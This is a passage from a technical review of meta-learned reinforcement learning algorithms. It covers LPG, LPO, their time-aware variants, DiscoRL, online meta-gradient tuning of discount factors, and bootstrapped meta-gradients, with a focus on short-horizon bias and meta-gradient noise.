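Other parts of LPG's set-up partly make up for the short window. The outer loop's objective includes a bonus for policy entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, which encourages exploration even when it doesn't pay off within five updates. Two other decisions depended on much longer runs. A separate search picks the agents' step sizes by their returns at the end of earlier lifetimes, and Oh and colleagues chose which version of the rule to keep by training agents on two Atari games.

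LPG beat advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of its 15 training environments, all small grid worlds and chains of states. The outer loop used A2C to estimate the meta-gradient, so the learned rule outperformed the algorithm used to train it. On 57 Atari games, which look nothing like the training environments, LPG agents outscored humans on 14, but A2C was still better overall. On *Yars' Revenge*, LPG agents settled too early on a mediocre strategy, which could be due to short-horizon bias or to the change of task.

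### Learned Policy Optimisation

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) learned a smaller part of the algorithm and scored it by how well agents performed at the end of training. They started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. For an action in the batch, let $r$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO's objective favors raising $r$ up to $1+\varepsilon$ when $A$ is positive and lowering it to $1-\varepsilon$ when $A$ is negative, where $\varepsilon$ is small, but gives no benefit for moving $r$ further.

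This is the same as maximizing the advantage minus a penalty, called a drift function:

$$D(r, A) = \max\big(0,\ [\,r - \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,]\,A\big).$$

Here "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Once $r$ leaves the range in the favorable direction, the penalty exactly cancels any further gain.

Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces PPO's drift function with a small neural network that takes transformed versions of $r$ and $A$. By construction, its output is never negative, and both the output and its slope are zero at $r = 1$. With any drift function that has these properties, the idealized algorithm is guaranteed never to make the policy worse in an update and to make it optimal eventually. A poor drift function can still make a finite run end with a much worse policy than a good one would.

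The outer loop uses ES, which estimates a gradient by randomly perturbing the network's weights. For each perturbed drift function, the outer loop trains an agent to the end and scores it by its final return. This avoids truncation, and it was practical because Lu and colleagues ran both the simulator and the learning algorithm in parallel on accelerator chips, training hundreds of agents per minute. LPO outperformed PPO on simulated bodies, including some that it had not trained on.

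### Adding the time remaining

Neither rule receives information about how much training is left. Two agents with the same recent experience get the same update, even if one has nearly finished training and the other has barely begun. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adds this information to LPG. The modified version, TA-LPG, receives $n/N$ and $\log N$ as extra inputs, where $n$ is the number of steps the agent has taken and $N$ is the number planned. The logarithm keeps the second input manageable when $N$ is large.

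TA-LPO, a version of LPO, receives LPO's original inputs $x$ and a second copy of them multiplied by $n/N$. Since $x$ is zero at $r = 1$, the second copy is also zero there, so the guarantee still holds. TA-LPO was trained on a single game at a single training length, so it did not need $\log N$ as an input.

Jackson and colleagues trained both new rules with ES, using the return at the end of training as the score. TA-LPG trains on many tasks, so they evaluated both members of each antithetic pair on the same randomly chosen task. The outer update depended only on which member got the higher return, which prevents tasks with large rewards from dominating. They also trained ordinary LPG with ES for the main comparisons, so the difference between LPG and TA-LPG there comes from the information about time.

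TA-LPG agents finished with higher returns than LPG agents at every training length tested, both on unfamiliar grid worlds and in Minigrid, a set of small mazes and rooms. On a task with sparse rewards, TA-LPG reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. On one with frequent rewards, it kept improving in long runs after LPG had leveled off.

At any given step, an agent with a long run ahead of it typically had a lower return than one whose run was due to end sooner, but it later passed the shorter run's final return. Scoring agents at the end of training allows for a rule that lowers returns midway in exchange for a higher final return, and the time inputs allow the size of this trade-off to vary with the length of the run.

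Much of the difference seems to come from exploration. With TA-LPG, policy entropy fell more slowly when $N$ was larger, but in all except the shortest runs it reached a similar low value by the end. With LPG, entropy followed the same course regardless of $N$. A rule without the time inputs can't fully suit both long and short runs, because an agent that explores long enough for a long run will still be acting too randomly when a short run ends.

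### From optimism to pessimism

TA-LPO's update rule changes over the course of training. Early on, it sets no upper limit on how far the probability of an action with a positive advantage can rise. If an action with a negative advantage has already become much less likely, the rule raises its probability again. Jackson and colleagues call this optimistic, since the agent keeps trying actions that have done badly so far. On average, the early updates also raise the probability of whichever actions the agent took, which keeps its choices varied.

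At the end of training, the rule does the opposite. It lowers the probability of actions with positive advantages if they have become much more likely, and it lets the probability of actions with negative advantages fall without limit. On average it discourages variety. By then the agent has no time left to benefit from finding out whether a bad action was just unlucky.

Jackson and colleagues trained TA-LPO on a simplified Space Invaders with 10 million steps per agent, then tested it on similar games and on simulated bodies with 50 million steps. It outperformed LPO and PPO on a wide range of these tasks, though with only three runs per task. In many cases it passed PPO only near the end of training, so PPO was often still ahead halfway through.

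Jackson and colleagues also gave LPG a tuned, hand-designed learning-rate schedule, but its returns barely changed, and TA-LPG still beat it at every training length. This makes sense if TA-LPG's advantage comes from exploration, because a learning-rate schedule changes the size of the updates but not which actions they favor. An entropy bonus that shrinks over training would be a more demanding baseline.

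### The same rule trained with meta-gradients

Jackson and colleagues also trained TA-LPG with LPG's original outer loop, which differentiates through five updates. The resulting rule gave lower final returns at every training length. It also did not adapt consistently to $N$, and the training curves for different lengths were indistinguishable. The size of the updates changed with $n/N$, but in nearly the same way for short and long runs.

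A short horizon should produce roughly this result. In the noisy quadratic, the greedy step size depends only on the current errors, so giving a greedy outer loop the run length would not change the step size. A greedy rule could still make some use of the fraction $n/N$, which roughly indicates how much the agent has learned. But exploring at update 100 to get a better policy at update 10,000 does not improve a score measured at update 105.

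Jackson and colleagues conclude more cautiously that truncated meta-optimization may be unable to find far-sighted algorithms. Even that goes a little beyond the evidence, because switching to ES changed several things besides the horizon. ES smooths the score, and its noise is of a different kind from the meta-gradient's. The ES version also uses only the ranking within each pair, which balances the training tasks in a way that the meta-gradient does not.

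LPG's entropy bonus is another possible cause. Its weight is constant throughout a lifetime, so it works against the late drop in entropy that helped the ES-trained rule. Any of these differences could have lowered the returns. They are a less natural explanation for the failure to adapt to $N$, but a poorly optimized rule might fail to use one of its subtler inputs. I would be surprised if truncation didn't contribute, but the experiment can't show how much it did.

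### Separating the horizon from the estimator

A cleaner experiment would keep ES and vary only the horizon. It would train TA-LPG with scores taken after 5, 50 or 500 updates or at the end of training, using the same perturbations, pairing and tasks each time. If the five-update version did not adapt to $N$ but versions with longer horizons increasingly did, truncation would be the cause. If the five-update version adapted as well as the full one, the cause would lie in the meta-gradient.

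In the short versions, each agent should continue from where its last window ended, as in LPG, because if it restarted, the scores would cover only the beginning of training. Whole-lifetime ES uses far more agent updates for each change to the rule, so the comparison should be run once with equal numbers of outer steps and once with equal compute.

Lengthening the meta-gradient's window would also help, but the results would be harder to interpret. *NoiseRater* (2026) describes a network that learns which noise samples are most useful for training an image generator. The network failed to learn a useful ranking within 2,000 outer steps when the unroll was seven updates long and the outer step size was unchanged. The paper attributes this to noisier, less stable meta-gradients. A longer window can therefore reduce the bias but still produce a worse rule, unless the researcher retunes the outer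 loop for each length.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the strongest evidence that truncation need not ruin a learned rule. Like LPG, it trains agents to make predictions with no preset meaning, and a neural network sets the targets for both the predictions and the policy. Unlike LPG agents, DiscoRL agents also make separate predictions for each action, and the outer loop learns from much harder environments than LPG's did.

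*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the DiscoRL paper, explains that DiscoRL's outer loop backpropagates through a window of agent updates. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), the agents' lifetimes lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps. Even if each update used 10,000 new steps, a lifetime would contain 2,000 to 20,000 updates. DiscoRL reduced memory use with the mixed-mode differentiation of Kemaev and colleagues and several other techniques, but the computation for each meta-gradient still grows in proportion to the window's length.

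The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Its interquartile mean score on them (the average of the middle half of the results) was 13.86, higher than that of any published hand-designed rule. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, though it had trained on neither. Disco103, which learned from 103 environments, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, reaching human-level performance in the survival game Crafter.

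A truncated method can do so well because much of what an update rule has to get right improves the agent quickly. For instance, working out which action led to a reward improves the policy at the next update. DiscoRL's predictions help with this, since they often spike just before large rewards. They let an agent account for rewards far ahead in its task, even if the truncation window covers only a few updates.

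Averaging meta-gradients over many agents also reduces their noise. Disco57 averaged over 128 agents and Disco103 over 206, using 1,024 and 2,048 TPU cores respectively for about two and a half days. The competing algorithms are not especially adapted to long training runs. Researchers chose and tuned PPO and its relatives by their final results, but PPO applies the same formula throughout training. A learned rule can beat it by using each batch of experience better, even if the rule explores too little for a long run.

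DiscoRL shows that a truncated meta-gradient can find an excellent rule, but not how much a longer horizon would improve it. The rule's inputs are the agents' outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, so it has no direct information about when training will stop. Adding $n/N$ and $\log N$ to these inputs and varying the window would test whether the result of Jackson and colleagues holds at this scale.

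### Later tests of discovered rules

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, on a task in which simulated robots navigate together. Disco103 was behind after about 131,000 steps but ahead after eight times as many. If it favored quick results, one might expect the reverse. However, even the longer run was about a twentieth as long as DiscoRL's shortest lifetime, so this is weak evidence about how Disco103 performs near the end of a long lifetime.

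Gaspard followed DiscoRL's procedure on a small budget, with 16 randomly generated environments and lifetimes of 100,000 to 1 million steps. The resulting rule improved on its untrained starting point in all 26 test games, but it usually did worse than DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, and agents learned slowly with it. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upward, agents still failed almost every time after 500,000 steps, while DQN was already close to its final score. By 4 million steps, four of the five agents had learned the task, although no lifetime in the outer loop had lasted that long. This doesn't look like short-horizon bias either. The slow start more likely came from a lack of practice with delayed rewards, since Gaspard's environments gave a reward at every step and reset after 128 steps.

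### Language models and whole-lifetime scores

In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of learning reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained LPG with meta-gradients and their other neural-network rules with ES, so they did not compare meta-gradients and ES on the same rule. They also tested an approach that makes full training runs practical: a language model proposes an algorithm as code, the system trains agents with it, and the model uses the results to propose a better one. Such searches usually try tens of algorithms, whereas evolving code by random changes can take thousands.

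When the search started from PPO's drift function, the language model's proposals did worse than LPO on the training tasks but better than every other method on unfamiliar ones. Results were mixed on OPEN, a learned optimizer whose many inputs include the fraction of training elapsed. The approach failed on a version of OPEN without memory, where the language model could not make good use of the extra inputs and many of its proposals produced errors. On a recurrent version, the search started from Adam and found an optimizer that did better than the original network on unfamiliar tasks. But this optimizer was very similar to Adam, and later proposals that used more of the inputs did much worse. The language model was o3-mini, which is far weaker than current models, so the approach may work better with a newer one. The approach also needs a good algorithm to start from, and Goldie and colleagues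 had none for LPG.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a learned update rule over whole lifetimes without using ES on the rule's weights. The agents play repeated two-player games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, against opponents that may also be learning. The outer loop adds random noise to the policy changes that the rule produces, then reinforces the changes that led to better results over the rest of the lifetime. It does not differentiate through either player's learning. In tournaments against established methods, the rule had the highest average normalized score.

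A lifetime here has only 100 updates, so scoring all of it takes little compute, but the score still favors early results. It averages the agent's mean performance over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, so the first ten updates count in all four means and the last fifty in only one. Each of the first ten therefore has 17 times the weight of each of the last fifty. A rule that gives up one point per update during the first ten in order to do better afterward must gain about 0.7 points per update over the other 90 to break even, compared with 0.11 under equal weights. Lee and colleagues chose these weights so that the rule would adapt quickly without declining later, but the weights also make a long period of exploration harder to justify.

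## Discount factors tuned during a single run: what a longer look-ahead costs

Lee and colleagues can score whole agent lifetimes because each one is short and they can run as many as they like. A researcher training one large agent has only one lifetime and can't wait until it ends to judge the settings. Online meta-gradient methods adjust the settings while the agent learns, and usually evaluate each adjustment by its effect one update later. Researchers have found that a longer look-ahead makes the meta-gradient more accurate on average but also much noisier.

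### Adjusting the discount after every update

A low discount factor makes an agent short-sighted, but it often speeds up early learning. Some engineers therefore start with a low value and raise it by hand as the agent improves. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, automated this. Their agent updates its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the current discount $\gamma$. The program then scores $\theta'$ on other experience with a fixed reference discount $\gamma'$, and moves $\gamma$ in the direction that would have improved the score:

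$$\Delta\gamma = -\beta\,\frac{\partial J'(\theta', \gamma')}{\partial \theta'}\,z', \qquad z' = \mu z + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \gamma}.$$

Here $J'$ is the outer loss, $\beta$ the outer step size and $f$ the change in the agent's weights. The trace $z$ approximates the total effect of $\gamma$ on the weights so far. The exact calculation would multiply $z$ by a large matrix at every update, but Xu and colleagues replace that matrix with a single number $\mu$ between 0 and 1. In their Atari experiments they set $\mu$ to 0, which gives a horizon of one update.

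They used the same method to tune $\lambda$, which controls how far the agent relies on rewards it has collected rather than on its value function's predictions. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) extends the method to the weights of the terms in the agent's loss.

An agent with a fixed discount of 0.995, which the researchers had already tuned by hand, reached a median score of 212% of human performance over 57 Atari games. With 0.995 as the reference discount, the median rose to 268% when the outer loop tuned $\gamma$ and to 293% when it tuned both settings. These figures are for games that begin from positions reached by human players. A discount that rose on a hand-made schedule would have been harder to beat than the fixed one.

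The score includes distant rewards, through $\gamma'$ and the value function, so a one-update look-ahead doesn't in itself favor a low $\gamma$. But it can work against a change in $\gamma$ that makes the next few updates worse and later ones better. For example, a value function trained for a low discount predicts poorly just after the discount rises. To reduce this early drop in accuracy, Xu and colleagues gave the current settings to the policy and the value function as extra inputs. Without those inputs, tuning $\gamma$ gave a median of 183%, which is worse than not tuning it.

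### The best sequence of settings

Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, define what an online method would ideally find. At update $t$ of a run of $T$ updates, it is the sequence of future settings that gives the best agent at the end:

$$\eta^{*}_{t:T-1} = \arg\min_{\eta_t, \dots, \eta_{T-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L'(\theta_T)\big],$$

where $\mathcal L'$ is the outer loss with fixed reference settings. Nobody can compute this for a realistic agent. If each action lasts the usual four frames, one of the Atari runs above has about 78,000 updates, so a sequence of values for $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ contains about 156,000 numbers. The loss isn't convex in those numbers, so a search can get stuck. Since the agent's experience is random, even comparing two sequences would take many complete runs from the same starting point.

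According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), online methods, which learn within a single lifetime, usually differentiate through only one update, though some have done better with several.

### A look-ahead that leaves the agent's update alone

To test longer look-aheads fairly, Bonnet and colleagues kept the agent's own training the same and changed only how the outer loop computes the meta-gradient. At each update, the program does the following:

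1. Starting from the current weights, it makes $n$ trial updates with the current settings, collecting new experience for each.
2. It scores the resulting weights on further experience and differentiates back through all $n$ updates.
3. It uses this meta-gradient to adjust the settings.
4. It keeps the first trial update as the agent's real one and throws the others away.

The agent therefore makes the same number of updates, on the same amount of data, whatever the value of $n$. But the look-ahead also uses experience that the agent never learns from. Unless the program reuses some of it, each real update takes two batches when $n = 1$ and eleven when $n = 10$. The comparison measures the quality of the signal and leaves out this extra experience, which a researcher with a limited number of environment steps would have to count.

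Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, avoided this waste by keeping every update. Their outer loop learned extra prediction tasks that help an agent form useful internal features, by differentiating through an unroll of several real updates and summing the losses along the way. They report that looking beyond one update was essential. The drawback is that the outer loop adjusts its meta-parameters only once per unroll.

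### Bias against a 40-step average

Bonnet and colleagues measured bias and noise on a ten-state chain designed by Xu and colleagues. The agent moves along the chain automatically and only has to predict the total reward. Half the states give a fixed reward of 0.1, and the other half give random rewards that average zero. Each state has its own discount factor, which good tuning should raise toward 1 where the reward is reliable and lower toward 0 where it is noise.

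They first averaged 256 meta-gradients at every update to remove most of the noise. Look-aheads of five and ten updates then gave faster learning and better predictions than a look-ahead of one.

To measure the bias itself, they needed a substitute for the ideal sequence. They used the average of 2,048 meta-gradients that each looked 40 updates ahead, and defined

$$\text{bias}(n) = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^{(n)}_\eta\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^{(40)}_\eta\big] \Big\rVert.$$

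As $n$ grew, the bias fell and the variance rose. Some of the fall comes from how bias was measured, because this measure must reach zero at $n = 40$. The measure also excludes any effect that a setting has more than 40 updates later. A meta-gradient computed over 40 updates is probably larger than one computed over a single update, so some of the distance between them may reflect size rather than direction. The outer loop used the Adam optimizer, which largely compensates for a constant difference in size.

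### Snake

The harder test was the game Snake on a 12-by-12 grid. The snake grows by one cell with each fruit, so it has to plan further ahead to avoid running into itself. The highest possible return is 143. The outer loop tuned $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the weights of the terms for the value function and the policy's randomness in the agent's loss. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The "Mixed" method is explained below.

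| Look-ahead | Final return | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient (one step = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed settings) | 67 (3) | – |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 (2) | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 (12) | 2.6 |

Among the unmixed versions, looking three updates ahead gave the best return, and looking ten ahead was hardly better than looking one ahead. The discount factor seemed to matter most of the four settings. It rose more slowly when the look-ahead was too short, because the score was myopic, or too long, because the signal was noisy.

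Three runs are very few for these comparisons. The one-step runs varied so much that the 29-point gap between them and the three-step runs is only about 1.6 standard errors. The gap between three and ten steps is clearer, at almost three standard errors. The fixed settings are also a weak baseline. Bonnet and colleagues found afterward that a discount higher than their starting value of 0.99 improved performance, so a short manual search would have narrowed the gap between the fixed and tuned settings.

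### Where the noise comes from

As the number of steps increases, the noise in the meta-gradient grows faster than the useful part. Some growth in the standard deviation is harmless, because settings that stay in place for ten updates should have up to roughly ten times the effect of settings that last for one. But even divided by the number of steps, the standard deviation rises from 1.5 at three steps to 1.7 at five and 2.4 at ten.

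Bonnet and colleagues suspect that a longer look-ahead does harm because the meta-gradient contains a product of matrices, which can explode over a long unroll. In a direction where the inner loss has curvature $h$ and the step size is $\alpha$, each later update multiplies the effect of an early one by $1 - \alpha h$. The product grows if the loss curves downward or if $\alpha h$ exceeds 2, and any randomness in the early update grows with it. A factor of 1.1 per update becomes 2.4 over nine updates. Xu and colleagues' trace can't grow this way because $\mu$ is at most 1, but it leaves out the curvature.

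### Mixing several look-aheads

Instead of choosing one value of $n$, Bonnet and colleagues average the meta-gradients for every look-ahead from 1 to $n$, with less weight on the longer ones:

$$\bar g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, g_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\kappa^{i-1}}{1+\kappa+\dots+\kappa^{n-1}}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the meta-gradient from looking $i$ updates ahead, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1.

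The idea comes from TD($\lambda$), a classical method for learning value functions. An estimate of future reward can use one or more real rewards followed by a prediction of the rest. Estimates with more real rewards are less biased but noisier, and TD($\lambda$) averages all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each additional real reward. Similarly, $\kappa$ shrinks the weight of a meta-gradient for each additional update it looks ahead. With $\kappa = 0$ only the one-step meta-gradient remains, and with $\kappa = 1$ all look-aheads count equally. Bonnet and colleagues set $\kappa = 1 - 1/n$, so for $n = 3$ the weights are 47%, 32% and 21%.

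On Snake, mixing reduced the standard deviation at $n = 3$ from 4.6 to 1.7 and left the return about the same. At $n = 5$ it reduced the standard deviation from 8.6 to 2.6 and raised the return from 97 to 113. If the useful part of each meta-gradient grows in proportion to its look-ahead, the mixed versions have about 1.7 and 2.6 times the one-step signal, so their noise relative to the signal is about the same as for a single step, even though they take later updates into account. Mixing also makes the choice of $n$ less critical. It doesn't extend the horizon beyond $n$, and no version looked more than ten updates ahead on Snake.

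### When settings change the data

Noise may not be the only reason why the longer look-aheads did worse on Snake. The settings affect the agent's weights, the weights affect its actions, and its actions determine the data for later updates. Ordinary backpropagation through the updates treats those data as given. Vuorio and colleagues write out the full meta-gradient for a series of updates:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\Big(\nabla_\eta\theta^k\,\nabla_{\theta^k}\log p(\tau;\theta^k) + \sum_{j<k}\nabla_\eta\theta^j\,\nabla_{\theta^j}\log p(\mathcal D^j;\theta^j)\Big)R(\tau)\Big].$$

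$\mathcal D^j$ is the batch of experience for update $j$, and $R(\tau)$ is the return of an episode $\tau$ with the weights $\theta^k$. The inner sum is the sampling correction. It credits a setting for leading the agent to experience it learns from, which is a large part of the value of exploring. Most online methods leave this correction out. That does no harm with a look-ahead of one update, because the agent collects the only batch before the setting has any effect, or on the ten-state chain, where the agent takes no actions. But on Snake, each extra update in the look-ahead adds a batch that depends on the settings, and the meta-gradient leaves out that dependence.

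Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among 30 options with unknown average payoffs. The outer loop set two learning rates, one for the first eight updates and one for the rest. The problem is small enough that they could find the true meta-gradient by changing each learning rate slightly and rerunning whole lifetimes. This gradient is a better standard than a 40-step average because it includes every later effect.

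The learning rates settled at the best nearby values with the correction, but even a full-length meta-gradient moved them away without it. However, in lifetimes of 79 updates, the full corrected meta-gradient had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of the uncorrected one-update version. Collecting more data per inner update increases the variance further, because every episode in the batch adds a random term. Only averaging over more lifetimes reduces it.

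Lengthening the window generally reduced the bias of truncated meta-gradients, but not always. Truncation also distorts the correction, so at some settings the correction could increase the bias. In actual training, the correction still tended to lead to better learning rates. Evolution strategies (ES) need no correction because they rerun the lifetime with each perturbed setting. Their variance was high but grew more slowly with the length of the lifetime, and in one case it was lower than that of the full corrected meta-gradient.

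The second test was a 5-by-5 room with two objects, whose rewards of 1 and $-1$ swapped every 6,400 steps. A small network used recent rewards to set how strongly the agent's loss encouraged random actions. Vuorio and colleagues tried windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates, with three runs each. Window length had the largest effect. The correction seemed to help with short windows, but with long ones it made the outer loop very slow. ES learned quickly and then drifted away from the good settings it had found.

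On these problems, lengthening the window reduced bias with less added variance than strengthening the correction did, so it is the better thing to try first. Vuorio and colleagues also advise against several existing methods, including DiCE, that estimate the second derivatives of the agent's expected return. The agent learns from a finite sample, so the right derivative is that of the sampled update, and using the expected one adds bias. Subtracting a value function's predictions from the returns, a standard way to reduce noise, can also bias the correction if the value function learned from the same data. They found none of the estimators good enough to train complex learned algorithms over long lifetimes.

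### Truncation inside a single update

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also compares exact and truncated meta-gradients. It trains a world model, a network that generates imagined video in which a robot's policy can practice. The outer loop adjusts the world model so that the policy does better in a simulator after one update on imagined experience. The truncation depth $K$ is the number of imagined time steps that the program differentiates through within that update. Even the "exact" meta-gradient looks only one policy update ahead, so the comparison does not measure the effect of looking further ahead than that.

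On two small tasks, the meta-gradient with $K = 2$ imagined steps had cosine similarities of 0.74 and 0.71 with the exact meta-gradient, which correspond to angles of about 42 and 45 degrees. On a set of long robot tasks, the success rate was 74% with $K = 1$, 81% with $K = 2$ and about 80% with $K = 3$ or 4. Two imagined steps were therefore enough for this method, but this doesn't show how many policy updates an outer loop should look ahead.

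### The wrong value function

An outer loop can also favor short-sighted settings because it measures the return wrongly. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found such an error in common methods. The outer loss should judge an action by

$$r + \gamma'\,V^{\gamma'}(s'),$$

where $V^{\gamma'}(s')$ is the expected future reward from the next state under the reference discount. But the agent has trained its value function with its own discount $\gamma$, and the methods use that one, $V^{\gamma}$, instead.

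Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 1.1 fifty steps later. With $\gamma' = 1$, the second is better. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent's value function discounts the later reward to about 0.08. The outer loss then favors the immediate reward, so it scores a low $\gamma$ as better and lowers it further. More samples or a longer look-ahead would not correct this, because the outer loop would still undervalue distant rewards when it scored the final weights.

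Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre demonstrated the failure on a small task where the first action has delayed consequences. They started $\gamma$ at 0.95, deliberately too low, and supplied exact value functions so that only the choice of discount could cause errors. Over ten runs, agents whose outer loss used $V^{\gamma}$ never raised the discount enough and settled on the short-sighted policy. This happened with ordinary meta-gradients and with bootstrapped ones, which have the agent match a later version of itself. When the outer loss used $V^{\gamma'}$ instead, agents solved the task with either kind of meta-gradient.

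In practice the exact values are unknown, so the fix is to add a second output to the value network and train it with $\gamma'$. Its errors don't change the layers it shares with the first output, so the agent's own value function learns as before. On a 6-by-6 version of Snake, with $\gamma$ starting at 0.8, the discount rose faster and the agent learned faster with the extra output. Agents without it also reached the maximum return eventually, so the error only slowed learning there. The error probably had little effect on the early part of the 2021 Snake runs, where $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ both started at 0.99.

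### Using several discounts at once

Some recent methods avoid having to find a single best discount. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) describes an agent that learns separate value estimates for several discounts and mixes them in each state, weighted by a measure of confidence in each. On two classic control tasks with delayed rewards, it learned better on average than agents with the best fixed discount, but a version with neural networks gained little on a simple balancing task. The confidence measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. The agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) also combines several horizons, and it found effective discounts as its task changed three times.

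These methods make the agent's planning within its task more flexible, but they don't account for how much training remains. *Planning to Learn* (2026) does so by including the remaining training budget in the loss. This requires no unroll, but the researcher must be able to specify in advance how the budget should affect the loss.

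## Bootstrapped meta-gradients: matching the learner's own later state

On Snake, a longer look-ahead made the meta-gradient noisier, because the program had to differentiate through every extra update. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to look further ahead without differentiating through the extra updates. The learner trains for a few more updates, and the outer loop treats the weights it reaches as a fixed target. The outer loop then adjusts the meta-parameters so that the learner gets close to that target sooner. The name comes from value functions, which agents commonly "bootstrap" by training them to match their own later predictions.

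### The update

Let $F$ be the fixed score from the beginning of this reference, written as a loss. Each adjustment of $\eta$ takes four steps:

1. The learner makes $K$ updates with the current $\eta$ and reaches the weights $\theta_K(\eta)$.
2. From there it makes $L-1$ more updates with the same $\eta$, then one ordinary gradient step on $F$. The result is the target $\tilde\theta$.
3. A matching function $d$ measures how far $\theta_K$ is from the target.
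4. The program treats $\tilde\theta$ as a constant, differentiates the distance through the first $K$ updates, and changes $\eta$ by

$$\eta' = \eta - \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, d\big(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K(\eta)\big).$$

The program needs to store only the first $K$ updates, however large $L$ is.

The simplest matching function is the squared Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. A change of a given size counts equally in any weight, although some weights hardly affect what the network does. The alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For an agent, these are the action probabilities under $\theta_K$ and under the target.

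The ordinary meta-gradient is a special case. Take the squared Euclidean distance and let the target be a single half-size gradient step away, $\tilde\theta = \theta_K - \tfrac12\nabla F(\theta_K)$. Then

$$\nabla_\eta \lVert\tilde\theta - \theta_K\rVert^2 = -2\Big(\frac{d\theta_K}{d\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}(\tilde\theta - \theta_K) = \Big(\frac{d\theta_K}{d\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla F(\theta_K),$$

which is the derivative of $F(\theta_K)$ by the chain rule.

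### Tuning one step size

Suppose the learner has one weight, the loss is $\theta^2/2$ and the outer loop tunes the step size $\eta$. With $\theta_0 = 10$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 1$, the first update gives $\theta_1 = (1-\eta)\theta_0 = 9$, and $d\theta_1/d\eta = -10$. The ordinary meta-gradient is $9 \times (-10) = -90$, so the outer loop raises the step size.

For the bootstrapped version, let the last step of the target have size ½. With $L=5$, four more updates at $\eta = 0.1$ bring the weight to 5.90, and the last step halves it to 2.95. The meta-gradient is $-2(2.95 - 9)(-10) = -121$. Other values of $L$ give:

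| $L$ | Target | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | −90 |
| 5 | 2.95 | −121 |
| 10 | 1.74 | −145 |
| very large | 0 | −180 |

A more distant target makes the meta-gradient up to twice as large but doesn't change its sign, because the later updates move the weight in the same direction as the first.

The sign can change when short-term and long-term progress conflict. Take the two-dimensional noisy quadratic again, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, after 50 updates at a step size of 1. With $K=1$, the ordinary meta-gradient is about $+0.96$ on average, so the outer loop lowers the step size too soon. With a squared Euclidean distance and $L \ge 2$, the average bootstrapped meta-gradient is

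$$2 - 7.23\,(1-\rho), \qquad \rho = 0.995 \times 0.99^{L-1}.$$

The 2 comes from noise in the steep direction. The other term comes from the shallow direction, where $\rho$ is the share of the error that remains at the target. The total is negative from $L = 33$ on and about $-2.6$ at $L = 100$, so the outer loop no longer cuts the step size at this point. If the step size stayed at 1, the total would become positive again around update 90.

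This result depends on the matching function as well as on $L$. If the distance weights each direction by its curvature, as the loss does, the shallow term becomes a hundred times smaller and the meta-gradient stays positive for every $L$. As the target approaches the minimum, that weighted distance becomes twice the excess loss at step $K$, so the outer loop again optimizes the short-horizon score. KL divergence can have the same problem. Flennerhag and colleagues point out that, for a classifier, the divergence from a target that gives the correct label with certainty equals the ordinary loss.

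### What the guarantee covers

Flennerhag and colleagues prove that a suitable target improves the learner's score after $K$ updates. Write $g = \nabla F(\theta_K)$, $J = d\theta_K/d\eta$ and $G = JJ^\top$. An ordinary meta-gradient step moves $\theta_K$ in the direction $-Gg$. For small positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the bootstrapped update changes the score by

$$F(\theta_K(\eta')) - F(\theta_K(\eta)) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big[d(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K - \alpha Gg) - d(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K)\Big] + o\big(\beta(\alpha+\beta)\big).$$

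The bracket is negative if moving $\theta_K$ slightly along $-Gg$ brings it closer to the target. Such targets always exist when the ordinary meta-gradient isn't zero, and $\theta_K - \alpha Gg$ is one of them. The proof assumes no noise and a differentiable, convex $d$ with a minimum of zero.

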